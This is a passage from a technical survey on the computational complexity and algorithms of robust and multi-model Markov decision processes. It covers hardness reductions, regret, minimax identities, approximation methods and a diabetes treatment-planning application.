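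This construction fails if the reward also depends on the next state, because s is no longer recorded when the process leaves the factor's state. Keeping a separate copy of the factor for each s would fix this, but all the copies would have to use the same w_i, which links them again. In an ordinary MDP, the planner can replace such a reward with its average over next states, but here that average depends on the unknown probabilities.

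With linked sets, learning from experience can also raise the guarantee, which it never does in discounted problems with (s,a)-rectangular sets. In an example in the notes with r = 1, two states and two actions, the best memoryless policy guarantees −3.33 at γ = 0.9. A policy that observes where the first move leads, and from the third move onwards acts as if the same state will keep coming up, guarantees −2.66.

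### Which sets fit the Bellman equation?

Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024), in *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, asked which uncertainty sets allow a planner to evaluate every memoryless policy with a robust Bellman equation that gives the right worst case for all rewards, discount factors and starting distributions. Among convex, closed and bounded sets, only the s-rectangular ones, which include the (s,a)-rectangular ones, allow this.

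The proof relies on a property called simultaneous solvability, which requires that, for any choice of a linear function of the probabilities at each state, a single model in the set minimises all these functions at once. The alloys don't have this property, since p = 0.1 is worst for grinding and p = 0.9 is worst for welding.

The case γ = 0 shows why the property is necessary. Each state's value is then a linear function of its own transition probabilities, and the Bellman equation minimises each function separately. From a random start, the true worst case equals the average of these minima only if one model attains all of them. If the set is convex, we can choose functions that are each minimised at a single corner. The property then forces the set to contain every combination of such corners, which makes it rectangular.

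Linking the uncertainty across states can also make the best policy depend on where the process starts. The notes prove that, with at least two states and two actions, s-rectangular sets are the only convex, closed and bounded sets for which some policy is always optimal from every starting distribution. For example, suppose one state gives an average reward of 1 − p whatever the planner does. In another state, the planner can take 0 or accept a bet worth 2p − 1 on average, with the same unknown p between 0 and 1. A planner who starts in the second state should refuse the bet, which loses 1 on average if p is 0. But if the process is equally likely to start in either state, refusing guarantees only 0, while accepting half the time gives an average reward of 0.25 whatever p is, because the bet's gains offset the other state's losses as p changes.

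The theorem about the Bellman equation leaves several possibilities open:

- It covers all rewards, so a linked set may still work for a restricted class of them, as factor sets do. However, Grand-Clément and colleagues show that in such cases some rectangular set gives the same results. A planner who uses a linked set of this kind to avoid pessimism therefore gains nothing.
- It applies to convex sets. Suppose two unknown probabilities can be (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 1) or (1/2, 1/2). This set is not rectangular, but the equation still works because the middle point is never the only worst case.
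- It concerns equations with one number per original state. The adaptive budget needs more numbers, but backward induction still solves it.

The theorem also does not prove that any problem is NP-hard. With a single unknown p, the value of a fixed memoryless policy is a ratio of two polynomials in p, and standard algebraic algorithms can find its minimum in polynomial time. The hardness proofs above need many unknowns.

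### Balls around an estimate

Kumar and colleagues study a linked set of all models whose total distance from an estimate, measured over all states and actions together in an L_p norm, is at most β. For p = 2 this set is a ball, and its rectangular relaxation is much larger. In ten dimensions, a ball fills only about 0.25% of the smallest cube that contains it. Volume is a rough guide to pessimism, because pessimism depends on the worst point in the set. If 100 errors each do the same small amount of harm per unit, the worst point of the cube does about ten times as much harm as the worst point of the ball.

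Their method treats nature's total allowance β as a budget to divide among the states and actions. Each way of dividing it gives an (s,a)-rectangular set, and the ball is the union of all these sets. Within each one, nature's worst choice has a simple form. It shifts probability between next states in one common direction k, by an amount b(s, a) that depends on the state and action. This leads to a formula for the worst-case value of a policy π:

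J_worst = J − γ · max_{b, k} [ ⟨k, v⟩ · ⟨d, b⟩ / (1 + γ⟨k, v_b⟩) ].

Here J is the policy's value under the estimated model, v lists the values of the states, d measures how often the policy visits each state, and ⟨ , ⟩ multiplies two lists entry by entry and sums the results. In ⟨d, b⟩, b is the shift at each state, averaged over the policy's actions. The product in the numerator is large when nature moves probability away from high-value states and does so in states the policy visits often. The denominator corrects for the effect of the shifts on later visits, and v_b lists the values the states would have if the shifts b were the rewards. Once nature chooses b and k, the estimated model determines the rest.

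This simplification is useful but does not settle the complexity. The formula still contains a product of two unknowns, and it holds only when β is small enough that no probability in the set becomes negative. Kumar and colleagues show that the 2013 reduction from integer programming does not carry over to a ball, because the reduction needs many separate constraints and a ball has only one. They call these problems "potentially tractable" but prove neither a polynomial-time bound nor a hardness result.

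### Improving a policy in small steps

Without a Bellman equation, a planner can still try to improve a policy gradually with projected subgradient descent, which repeatedly finds the worst model for the current policy and adjusts the action probabilities slightly in the direction that helps in that model. This method works with any set of models for which finding the worst one is easy, such as a finite list, which is a special kind of linked set.

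Several papers had claimed that this method always finds a nearly optimal policy in a polynomial number of steps. They relied on subgradient dominance, the property that whenever a policy is far from optimal, some small change improves it noticeably. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) refuted the claim in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* with an example that has two models, three states and two actions. At γ = 0.9, always taking the second action has a worst-case cost of 0.505, compared with 0.1 for always taking the first. But every small change to the worse policy raises its worst-case cost, because changes that lower the cost under one model raise it under the other. The method can therefore stay near this policy for ever.

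No other method can succeed in general unless P = NP. Kitamura and colleagues reduce 3-SAT to the problem of finding a memoryless policy within ε of the best one for a finite list of models. If all costs lie between 0 and 1, the problem is NP-hard for every fixed γ and every

ε < γ³ / (2(1 − γ)).

At γ = 0.9 the limit is about 3.6, on a scale where no policy can cost more than 10. Evaluating a policy is easy here, since one can compute its cost in each model in turn. The difficulty lies in finding a good policy, which is a separate problem from the one in the 2013 proof, which concerned only evaluation.

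Linking only the costs across states can also make robust planning NP-hard. This happens when the transition probabilities come from a finite (s,a)-rectangular set and the costs from a finite list. This case includes robust planning with several constraints, such as limits on both fuel and risk.

Subgradient descent works if the starting distribution includes every state and each policy has only one worst transition model. Penalizing nature's choice of model for departing from an estimate often ensures the second condition. The method also works for (s,a)-rectangular sets and for factor sets whose costs do not depend on the next state. Whether it works for s-rectangular sets is still an open question.

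### Regret links the states again

A robust planner may pay too much attention to a model in which every policy does badly. Regret corrects for this by comparing a policy with the best one for the same model. If V*_u is the best value in model u and V^π_u is the value of policy π there, the robust regret of π is

max_u ( V*_u − V^π_u ).

Engelen, Junges and colleagues (2026) prove in *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* that checking whether a given policy's regret is below a threshold is coNP-hard even when the uncertainty set is (s,a)-rectangular. This means it is at least as hard as confirming that a Boolean formula has no satisfying assignment. In the same setting, finding the lowest regret a memoryless policy can achieve is both NP-hard and coNP-hard.

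Their simplest example has one uncertain choice and γ = 1/2. An attempt fails with probability x, which can be anything from 0 to 1. One policy tries again after a failure and the other gives up. Their values are (1 − x)/(1 − x/4) and 1 − x, so each does worst at x = 1, where both are worth 0. The difference between them is

x(1 − x) / (4 − x),

which is 0 at both ends and largest at x = 4 − 2√3 ≈ 0.54. The product x(1 − x) is back, although the set is rectangular. To make the difference large, nature must let attempts fail often enough for a second try to matter, but not so often that the second try fails as well.

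The proof of coNP-hardness uses this conflict to enforce consistency. For each place where a variable occurs in a 3-SAT formula, nature sets separate bits, independently of all the others. Two policies read the same bits:

- The clause policy adds 1 to the difference if every clause contains a true literal according to its own bits.
- The consistency policy picks a variable at random and adds 1 if all the bits for that variable agree.

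If the formula is satisfiable, nature can make the difference 2 by using a satisfying assignment. Otherwise it must leave a clause unsatisfied or give some variable inconsistent values, so with n variables the difference is at most 2 − 1/n. For example, nature can satisfy both of the clauses x and ¬x only by making x true in one place and false in the other, and the difference is then 1. Evaluating either policy alone is easy because nature can set each bit separately. When the two policies are compared, nature gets a larger difference by keeping the bits consistent, which has the same effect as linking them in the uncertainty set.

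Regret compares a policy with the best policy for each model rather than with one fixed policy, so Engelen and colleagues alter the MDP to make the clause policy optimal in every model. The regret of the consistency policy then equals the difference above plus a known constant. In the proof that minimising regret is NP-hard, the planner's policy instead encodes a truth assignment, and the benchmark policy selects a clause that the assignment makes false, if one exists.

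When the two policies share no uncertain choice, nature can choose the transitions for each separately, and comparing the policies takes polynomial time. If the uncertainty set itself also links states, checking a policy's regret is complete for ∀ℝ, the counterpart of ∃ℝ for statements that must hold for all real numbers.

Engelen and colleagues suggest preparing several policies in advance and choosing among them as the planner gathers evidence about the true model. In a simulated data centre with two unknown parameters, they divided the range of values into 100 cells, found the best policy for the middle of each cell and selected a few representative ones. The largest regret over 1,000 sampled models averaged 14.28 with one policy, 3.86 with two and 0.80 with ten. These figures assume that the planner always picks the best policy on its list. In tests with ten policies, a standard selection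 rule had identified the best one in only about half the runs after 10,000 rounds, although the policy it recommended was usually almost as good.

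## How hard is planning when the true model is one of a few candidates?

When the true model is one of a finite list of candidates, finding a good policy is hard because the same policy has to work for all of them. If the policy can use the history, the planner may also learn while acting which candidate is the true one.

Suppose the workshop's machine has stopped because of either an electrical or a mechanical fault. The owner has time for one repair, which restarts the machine only if it matches the fault. A free test beforehand indicates the right fault 80% of the time. The two faults are the two environments, and the owner sees everything else, including the test result. The probabilities of restarting the machine are as follows.

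| Policy | Electrical fault | Mechanical fault | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| always the electrical repair | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| always the mechanical repair | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| toss a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| follow the test | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

If both faults are equally likely, the first three policies all average 0.5, so the coin helps only an owner who cares about the worst case, while the test also helps one who cares about the average.

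### The environment as a hidden state

With prior weights, a multi-environment MDP is a POMDP whose states are the pairs (s, e) of a visible state and an environment, and whose observations are the visible states. Action a takes (s, e) to (s′, e) with probability P_e(s′ | s, a), and e never changes. The prior weights are the initial belief b about e, and Bayes' rule updates it after each step:

b′(e) = b(e) · P_e(s′ | s, a) / Σ_f b(f) · P_f(s′ | s, a).

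With equal weights, a test that points to an electrical fault raises the probability of that fault from 0.5 to 0.8.

The belief needs only one number per candidate model, because the planner sees the state s. In *MOMDPs*, Chadès, Carwardine and colleagues (2012) use this to speed up planning for wildlife conservation, where several experts may each supply a model of how a species responds to management. One of their problems has 81 visible states and two models, so the belief takes two numbers instead of 162.

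Once a planner is certain of the environment, it stays certain. This isn't true of POMDPs in general. The owner of the machine in the locked housing, for example, knows that it is sound just after a repair, but not after running it for a day. Bordais and Raskin (2026), in *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics*, express the difference through entropy, a measure of uncertainty. When the hidden part is fixed, entropy never rises on average, though a single misleading observation can still raise it. If the owner thinks an electrical fault has a probability of 25% and the test points to one, the probability becomes 57%, which is closer to 50%, so the owner is less certain than before.

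### Prior-weighted and worst-case values

The prior-weighted and worst-case problems are closely related. Over a finite horizon there are finitely many deterministic history-dependent policies d, and each has some value V_e(d) in each environment e. The planner can draw a policy at random with probabilities τ(d), while nature chooses weights w(e) for the environments. Von Neumann's minimax theorem for finite games then gives

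max_τ min_w Σ_{d,e} τ(d) w(e) V_e(d) = min_w max_τ Σ_{d,e} τ(d) w(e) V_e(d).

On the left, τ is fixed, and putting all the weight on the worst environment for τ minimizes the value. The left side is therefore the best worst-case value that the planner can achieve by drawing a policy at random. On the right, w is fixed, and a single optimal policy for those weights achieves the maximum. The right side is therefore the minimum, over all weights, of the best prior-weighted value.

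Such a draw is equivalent to randomising step by step, so with randomised history-dependent policies,

best worst-case value = min_w (best prior-weighted value under w).

Bordais and Raskin prove the same identity for a family of goals without a time limit.

In the workshop, let w be the prior weight of an electrical fault. Without the test, the best prior-weighted value is the larger of w and 1 − w. Its minimum is 0.5, at w = 1/2, which equals the worst-case value of the coin toss. With the test, the best value is the largest of w, 1 − w and 0.8. Its minimum is 0.8, for any w between 0.2 and 0.8, which equals the worst-case value of following the test. The identity requires randomised policies, since without the test any deterministic policy has a worst-case value of 0.

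With a less symmetrical test, the planner must use both the test and chance. Suppose the test recognises an electrical fault 90% of the time but a mechanical one only 60% of the time, and let w be the prior probability of an electrical fault. Following the test is worth 0.9w + 0.6(1 − w) = 0.6 + 0.3w, and always choosing the mechanical repair is worth 1 − w. These are equal at w = 4/13, where the best prior-weighted value reaches its minimum of 9/13, or about 0.69. The planner can guarantee 9/13 by choosing the mechanical repair whenever the test indicates a mechanical fault. When the test indicates an electrical fault, the planner chooses the electrical repair with probability 10/13 and the mechanical repair otherwise. This succeeds with probability 0.9 · 10/13 = 9/13 for an electrical fault and 0.6 + 0.4 · 3/13 = 9/13 for a mechanical one.

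The least favourable weights determine the best worst-case value, but not the policy that achieves it. At w = 4/13, following the test and always choosing the mechanical repair are both optimal for the weighted problem, but their worst-case values are 0.6 and 0, respectively. To achieve the best worst-case value, the planner has to mix the two policies in the right proportions.

The identity also helps with computation. Each deterministic policy's prior-weighted value is linear in w, so the best value is a maximum of linear functions and therefore convex. With two environments, one can find its minimum by repeatedly comparing the best values at the two weights that divide the interval into thirds, then discarding the outer third next to the higher value. Twelve rounds narrow w to an interval of width 0.008. If values lie between 0 and 1, the best value changes by at most as much as w does,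 so the minimum is also known to within 0.008.

For any number of environments, the minimum lies at a point where several of the linear functions meet. If the horizon is written in unary, the weights at some such point are fractions with polynomially many digits. A program can try all weights of that length one at a time, compute the best prior-weighted value for each by depth-first search, and keep the smallest value. The worst-case problem is therefore in PSPACE. The prior-weighted problem is also in PSPACE because it is a special case of a POMDP.

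### Why a fixed hidden part is enough for PSPACE-hardness

The reduction from quantified formulas to POMDPs already uses a hidden clause that never changes, but it also hides whether that clause is true yet. In a multi-environment MDP, that information would be part of the visible state. The reduction still works there if the process stops as soon as the clause becomes true.

Each of the m clauses has its own environment. Each of the n variables has three states, one where the variable is assigned a value and two that record whether that value was true or false. There are also a goal state with reward 1 and a dead-end state with reward 0.

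1. The planner and the coins set the variables as before, and the planner sees every value.
2. After each value, the process moves to the goal if that value makes the environment's own clause true. Otherwise it moves on to the next variable.
3. If the clause is still false after the last variable, the process moves to the dead end.

With 100 variables and 400 clauses, this takes 302 states and 400 environments.

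If the formula is true, following the winning strategy gives a value of 1 in every environment. If it is false, every deterministic policy can leave some clause false, and in that clause's environment the process has a positive probability of reaching the dead end. Randomising does not help, because a mixture of policies has value 1 in every environment only if each policy in it does. The planner can therefore achieve 1 exactly when the formula is true, both for the worst-case value and for the prior-weighted value with any positive weights.

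While the process runs, the planner learns that the values so far have not made the hidden clause true. But it could have used those values alone to list the clauses that remain possible. Observing the process adds nothing to the planner's record of choices and coin tosses until it reaches the goal, when no decisions remain.

In the earlier example with clauses (z ∨ y) and (¬z ∨ ¬y), the planner sets z before a coin sets y. If the planner makes z true, it reaches the goal at once in the first environment. If the process continues, the planner knows it is in the second, but the outcome now depends only on the coin. The values are 1 and 1/2, so the average is 0.75. If the planner instead sets z to true or false with equal probability, the value is 0.75 in both environments, which is also the best worst-case value.

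The belief has only m numbers, but as in the original reduction there can be exponentially many different beliefs, too many for a table.

Steimle (2019), in *Stochastic Dynamic Optimization Under Ambiguity*, gives a proof of this kind and credits Yann Le Tallec with the first one. In Steimle's proof, the process continues after the clause becomes true, with separate visible states for "already true" and "still false". The transitions as printed allow a later variable to make a true clause false again. The proof works if "already true" states lead only to other "already true" states. The planner can then see when the clause has become true, but this information doesn't help because later choices can't change the outcome.

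Chadès and colleagues prove PSPACE-completeness by a different reduction, in which the whole problem is to learn about the environment. They start from state disambiguation, which Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm had shown to be PSPACE-hard in 2003. In that problem, a player asks up to N questions to identify which of several possible states the world is in. If several answers to a question are consistent with the true state, one is picked at random. The player then names a state and, if correct, receives a reward that depends on the state. In the planning version, the possible states of the world are the environments, questions are actions, and answers are visible next states. Questions provide information but no reward, and the best next question can depend on all the answers so far.

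The hardness thus has two separate sources. In the clause construction, the planner commits itself before any useful information arrives, while in state disambiguation it can wait for information but has to decide what to ask. Both proofs require the number of environments to grow with the input size, so neither shows that a finite-horizon problem with two environments is hard. Bordais and Raskin cite an NP-hardness result for two environments, but it concerns reaching a goal without a time limit.

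### Policies that ignore the history

Many planners want a policy that does not depend on the history. A doctor, for example, may need a guideline that uses only the patient's age and current readings. In *Multi-model Markov Decision Processes*, Steimle, Kaufman and Denton look for a single policy that is no more complicated than one for a single model, which means a Markov policy.

A Markov policy can be much worse than a history-dependent one because its choices do not depend on earlier states. In an example from Steimle, the process passes through one of two states, depending on which candidate model is true, and then reaches a common state where the planner has to choose an action. A policy that uses the earlier state can choose correctly every time, but a Markov policy succeeds only half the time when the models have equal weight.

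For the prior-weighted problem, some deterministic policy is optimal among Markov policies. Over a finite horizon, the process visits each pair of a state and a time at most once, so with all other decisions fixed, the value is linear in the action probabilities at that pair, and a single action attains the maximum. Such a policy is also short, with one entry for each state and time, and backward induction evaluates it in each environment. Deciding whether a good enough Markov policy exists is therefore in NP when the horizon is in unary.

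Deciding whether some deterministic Markov policy reaches the goal in every environment is also NP-hard. The reduction is from 3-SAT and uses the construction above without its coin flips. There is one state for each variable, a goal and a dead end, and one environment for each clause. At each variable's state, the planner chooses true or false. If that choice makes clause j true, the process in environment j moves to the goal. Otherwise it moves to the next variable's state, or to the dead end after the last variable. A deterministic Markov policy is a truth assignment, and it reaches the goal in every environment exactly when the assignment satisfies the formula.

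The proof uses m environments, n + 2 states and n steps, although Steimle's text describes the construction as having a single decision step. Every transition is deterministic, so the hardness comes entirely from having to use the same actions in different environments. Le Tallec proved this result first as well. In *Computation of weighted sums of rewards for concurrent MDPs*, Buchholz and Scheftelowitsch (2018) proved that the corresponding problem for memoryless policies and discounted rewards is NP-hard.

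The reduction also limits what fast approximations can guarantee. With equal weights, a policy's value is the fraction of clauses that its assignment satisfies. Johan Håstad proved that even when a formula is satisfiable, finding an assignment that satisfies noticeably more than 7/8 of its clauses is NP-hard. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can always find a policy worth at least 90% of the best. Remembering the history doesn't help, because without coins it contains only the planner's own choices.

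### Why backward induction fails

Backward induction chooses the last action first, but here the best last action depends on how likely each environment is by then, which depends on the earlier actions. Steimle's example has two environments with weights 0.8 and 0.2. At the start, the planner goes left or right, and the process either reaches a fork or ends with no reward.

| Action at the start | Chance of reaching the fork in environment 1 | In environment 2 |
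|---|---|---|
| left | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| right | 0.1 | 0.1 |

At the fork, the planner bets on one of the environments and wins 1 if the bet is right. Backward induction with the original weights chooses environment 1, because 0.8 is more than 0.2. Going left and going right are then each worth 0.8 · 0.1 = 0.08. But going left and betting on environment 2 is worth 0.2 · 0.9 = 0.18. Reaching the fork after going left is evidence for environment 2 and raises its probability from 20% to 69%. Reaching it after going right isn't evidence for either environment, so environment 1 is still the better bet.

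A history-dependent planner can avoid this problem by adding the belief to the state, but it then has too many beliefs to consider. A Markov planner cannot avoid the problem, because it must take the same action at the fork for every history that leads there.

### Exact methods

Solvers for history-dependent policies handle only small problems. Steimle adapted a standard exact POMDP algorithm. On random problems with two states, two actions, two environments and five steps, the adapted algorithm took 89 seconds on average and more than 19 minutes in the worst case.

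Planning can be much faster when the algorithm tracks beliefs only about the hidden part of the state. Chadès and colleagues planned the protection of the Gouldian finch, a threatened Australian bird. On their problem with 81 visible states and two models, a standard exact POMDP algorithm took 704 seconds to plan four steps ahead, while a version that tracks beliefs this way took 0.6 seconds. With two visible states and four models, the time to plan five steps ahead fell only from 349 to 107 seconds. *Fast tracking stationary MOMDPs for adaptive management problems* (Peron et al., 2017) still describes solvers for such problems as converging very slowly on all but trivial cases.

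For Markov policies, one exact approach is a mixed-integer program, a linear program in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Let π_t(s, a) be 1 if the policy takes action a in state s at time t, and 0 otherwise. Each environment e has its own values v_{e,t}(s), with the constraints

v_{e,t}(s) ≤ r_e(s, a) + Σ_s′ P_e(s′ | s, a) · v_{e,t+1}(s′) + M(1 − π_t(s, a)).

If the policy takes action a, the last term is zero and the constraint limits the value to at most the return from a in that environment. If it doesn't, the large constant M keeps the constraint from having any effect. The program maximises the weighted sum of the starting values, and the shared unknowns π_t(s, a) ensure that the policy is the same in every environment.

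On the small problems above, Steimle solved this program in under a second on average and under ten seconds at worst. The best Markov policy was on average less than 0.1% below the best history-dependent one, and never more than 2% below. In 2,800 somewhat larger random problems, with at least four states, actions, environments and steps, the best Markov policy was on average within 0.46%, and always within about 5%, of the upper bound a planner could reach if it knew which environment was true. Memory therefore helped little in these problems. But their transition probabilities were random and unstructured, and a problem built around a test, like the workshop's, can behave very differently.

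Branch and bound uses the same upper bound to search policies. Ahluwalia, Steimle and Denton, in *Policy-based branch-and-bound for infinite-horizon Multi-model Markov decision processes*, fix the actions in some states across all environments and optimize the remaining actions separately for each environment. This requires solving one ordinary MDP per environment, and the weighted sum of the optimal values is an upper bound on the value of every policy with those fixed actions. If the bound is below the value of a policy already found, the search can skip all of those policies.

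In the fork example, before any actions are fixed, the planner can earn at most 0.1 in environment 1 and 0.9 in environment 2, so the bound is 0.08 + 0.18 = 0.26. The best bet differs between the two environments, so the search tries each bet in turn. Betting on environment 2 gives a bound of 0.18, and going left achieves it. Betting on environment 1 gives a bound of 0.08, so the search discards that bet and stops.

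Ahluwalia and colleagues' method is for memoryless policies and discounted rewards. In tests on random problems, machine maintenance and the timing of HIV treatment, it was faster than mixed-integer programming on the larger instances, though mixed-integer programming was adequate for small ones. Steimle had earlier developed a version of the method for finite horizons, which also outperformed a specialised method based on the mixed-integer program.

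### Fast approximations

The quickest approximation averages the candidate models into one MDP and solves that. In Steimle's experiments, the resulting policy was on average 3.5% below the best Markov policy, and 51.9% below it in the worst case. Averaging discards the correlation between outcomes in different states. For example, a job may need two steps that both succeed under one model and both fail under the other. If the two models have equal weight, the job succeeds half the time, but the averaged model treats the steps as independent and gives a probability of one quarter.

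Steimle's Weight-Select-Update algorithm keeps a separate table of values for each environment. It works backwards and at each state picks the action with the best weighted sum, using the original weights throughout. This method fails at the fork, but on the random problems its average loss was below 0.01% and its largest was 1%.

Su and Petrik, in *Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming*, correct the weights. Their algorithm starts from some policy and runs it forwards to compute b_{t,e}(s), the probability that the true environment is e and the process is in state s at time t. It then works backwards and picks the action that maximises

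Σ_e b_{t,e}(s) · q_{t,e}(s, a),

where q_{t,e}(s, a) is the value in environment e of taking action a and then following the current policy. These two passes repeat until the policy stops changing. The value never falls, because with the decisions at all other times fixed, it is linear in the decisions at time t. This is coordinate ascent, which improves one group of unknowns at a time.

Coordinate ascent can still stop at a suboptimal policy. In the fork example, suppose it starts with the policy of going left and betting on environment 1. The weights after going left are 0.08 for environment 1 and 0.18 for environment 2, so it switches the bet and finds the optimum. If it starts with going right and the same bet, the weights are 0.08 and 0.02, so it keeps the bet. With that bet, going left and going right are both worth 0.08, so the algorithm may keep going right. Only changing both decisions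 together would raise the value.

Su and Petrik prove that their algorithm never does worse than Weight-Select-Update and report that it did substantially better on several benchmarks. Their algorithm searches only Markov policies, but it also found better policies than existing algorithms that search history-dependent ones. The best history-dependent policy is always at least as good as the best Markov policy, but those algorithms have a much larger set to search and can end up further from the best policy in it.

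### Blood pressure and cholesterol treatment

Steimle applied Weight-Select-Update to the treatment of people with type 2 diabetes, who have a high risk of heart disease and stroke. At each yearly visit from the age of 54, a doctor can start any of six types of medication for blood pressure or cholesterol. Two well-known risk models, one from the Framingham Heart Study and one from the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association, give different estimates of how likely heart attacks and strokes are.

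The problem has 4,099 states, 64 actions, 20 steps and two models, so a mixed-integer program could need up to 5.2 million 0/1 variables. Weight-Select-Update took about 11 seconds, compared with about 9 seconds for solving either model alone. The results for women, with equal weights, are the quality-adjusted life years gained per 1,000 women compared with never starting treatment. This measure counts a year in poor health as less than a full year.

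| Policy | Gain in the ACC/AHA model | Gain in the Framingham model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| best for ACC/AHA | 205 | 1,401 | 803 |
| best for Framingham | −155 | 1,670 | 758 |
| Weight-Select-Update | 148 | 1,464 | 806 |

The Framingham model's best policy starts medication much more readily. If the ACC/AHA model is right, the side effects outweigh the benefits and women would do better with no treatment. This policy also has the best worst-case value. Women treated under it have fewer total quality-adjusted life years in the Framingham model than in the ACC/AHA model, so the Framingham model is its worst case, and no policy does better in that model. A worst-case planner therefore chooses this policy regardless of the harm in the ACC/AHA model. A planner that weights the models by prior probability has to take both into account.

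The upper bound on the average gain is 938, the average of 205 and 1,670. The policy from Weight-Select-Update is 132 below it, or 14% of the possible gain. The same gap is less than 1% of all the quality-adjusted life years that the women can expect, so percentage gaps depend heavily on the baseline the planner uses. For men, the gap is 28 quality-adjusted life years per 1,000, about 2% of the possible gain. The best Markov policy may be closer to these results than the gaps suggest, because the bound assumes that the doctor knows which risk model is right.

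## Does the several-models problem also become undecidable over an infinite horizon?

When the state is hidden and there is no time limit, no algorithm can decide whether a planner can reach a goal with probability arbitrarily close to one, or even estimate the highest probability of reaching it. Algorithms can do both when the uncertainty is instead over a finite list of candidate models. The planner can still have infinitely many beliefs, but the true model never changes, so what the planner learns about it stays valid.

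*The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2025) uses two card games to show the two ways a planner can learn. In one game, someone has removed a card from a deck of 52. The planner can look at the top card and shuffle it back in any number of times, then guesses once which card is missing. Each possible missing card is an environment. Seeing the queen of hearts rules out the environment in which that card is missing, so the set of possible environments can only shrink. The planner needs about 230 draws on average to see all 51 cards, and its guess is then certain to be right. The same few cards could keep coming up forever, but the probability of that is zero.

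In the other game, someone has added a duplicate of one card, and the planner has to guess which. Every card can appear in every environment, so no draw rules anything out and the planner has to rely on frequencies. Bordais and Raskin use a small version with two types of card, one of which has two copies and the other one. The planner draws the duplicated type with probability 2/3. If an outcome's probability differs by η between two environments, Hoeffding's inequality implies that

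2 ln(1/ε) / η²

samples are enough to tell them apart with an error of at most ε. Here η = 1/3, so 83 draws are enough to be right 99% of the time. More draws bring this closer to 100%, but the wrong type can always be ahead by chance.

A planner wins almost surely if a single policy succeeds with probability one in every environment, as in the game with the missing card. It wins limit-surely if, for every ε > 0, some policy succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε in every environment. The planner can win the game with the duplicate limit-surely but not almost surely, because the game's value is one but no policy attains it. This cannot happen in an ordinary MDP with a goal to reach.

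### When testing can do damage

In both card games, the player can draw another card without penalty. If the owner who has one attempt at repairing an electrical or mechanical fault can also repeat the 80%-accurate test without penalty, and the tests are independent, then enough tests bring the probability of success as close to one as desired. But suppose each test has a 5% chance of wrecking the machine.

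Testing once and following the result now succeeds with probability 0.95 · 0.8 = 0.76. The best policy is to test until one fault is ahead by two results. The machine survives a pair of tests with probability 0.95². Both results are right with probability 0.64, and they cancel out with probability 0.32, so the probability of success v satisfies

v = 0.95² · (0.64 + 0.32v),

which gives v ≈ 0.81. Waiting for a lead of three would raise the reliability of the diagnosis from 94% to 98%, but lower the probability of success to 0.77. The owner still has unlimited time, but can no longer use it to remove all the doubt.

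But a planner doesn't always need to identify the environment. If the wrong repair did no harm and the owner could make several attempts, trying both repairs would work without any test.

### Goals that concern the whole future

Research on these problems also covers parity and Rabin objectives, which are more general than reaching a goal. A parity objective gives each state a whole number and requires the smallest number that occurs infinitely often to be even. For example, giving 0 to a machine's service state and 1 to all other states requires that the machine be serviced infinitely often. A Rabin objective lists pairs of sets of states and requires that, for at least one pair, the process visits the one set infinitely often and the other only finitely often. Parity and Rabin objectives can express the same requirements, including reaching a goal and avoiding a set of bad states.

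The algorithms look for end-components, which are sets of states and actions within which the planner can stay forever and reach any state from any other. Under any policy in an MDP, the states that the process visits infinitely often form an end-component with probability one. Within an end-component, the best probability of meeting a parity objective is either 0 or 1, depending only on which transitions are possible.

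The table compares the complexity for parity objectives with that of reaching a goal in a POMDP.

| Question | Fixed number of environments | Any number | POMDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the planner win almost surely? | P | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| Can it win limit-surely? | P | PSPACE-complete | undecidable |
| What is the value, to within ε? | NP-hard from two environments | in EXPSPACE | undecidable |

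EXPSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with an exponential amount of memory.

### Two environments

The first results, from 2014, were for two environments. Raskin and Sankur (2018), in *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes*, give a polynomial-time algorithm for deciding whether a planner can reach a goal almost surely:

1. Find the states from which the planner could reach the goal with probability one in either environment if it knew which one it was in.
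2. Keep only the actions that never lead out of this set in either environment.
3. Check that in each environment the planner can still reach the goal with probability one using these actions.

If a transition is possible in only one environment, observing it identifies the environment, and the state it leads to only has to be winning in that environment.

If the check succeeds, the planner can alternate between a good policy for one environment and a good policy for the other, following each for as many steps as there are states. Each round has at least a fixed positive chance of reaching the goal in the true environment, and the steps meant for the other environment don't prevent the planner from reaching it later. The planner can also choose between the two policies at random at every step, which requires no memory.

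The restriction to safe actions is necessary for winning almost surely, but not for winning limit-surely. Suppose pressing the start button starts a machine of make A one time in ten and never starts make B. Make B starts only after the owner removes a certain part, but removing it ruins make A. An owner who removes the part after 44 failed attempts always succeeds with make B, and fails with make A with probability 0.9^44, which is less than 1%. Waiting longer reduces this risk but never eliminates it, because the owner must eventually remove the part to succeed with make B.

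Raskin and Sankur's polynomial-time algorithm for limit-sure winning looks for both kinds of evidence. The first comes from end-components that the two environments share but with different transition probabilities, where the planner can take samples. The second comes from end-components of one environment that, in the other, the process would eventually leave for a winning state, as with pressing the button. The algorithm then turns the winning components into goals and checks whether the planner can reach a goal almost surely.

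### Winning almost surely with any number of environments

With more environments, the planner may have to remember which ones are still possible. Suppose there are three environments and a wrong guess is fatal. One question is answered "yes" only in environment 1, and another is answered "no" only in environment 3. The first question narrows {1, 2, 3} to {1} or {2, 3}, and the second narrows it to {1, 2} or {3}, so asking both always identifies the environment.

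van der Vegt, Jansen and Junges (2023), in *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs*, prove that deciding whether a planner can reach a goal almost surely is PSPACE-complete. The previous section's reduction from quantified formulas already proves hardness, because it asks whether the planner can reach a goal with probability one in every environment.

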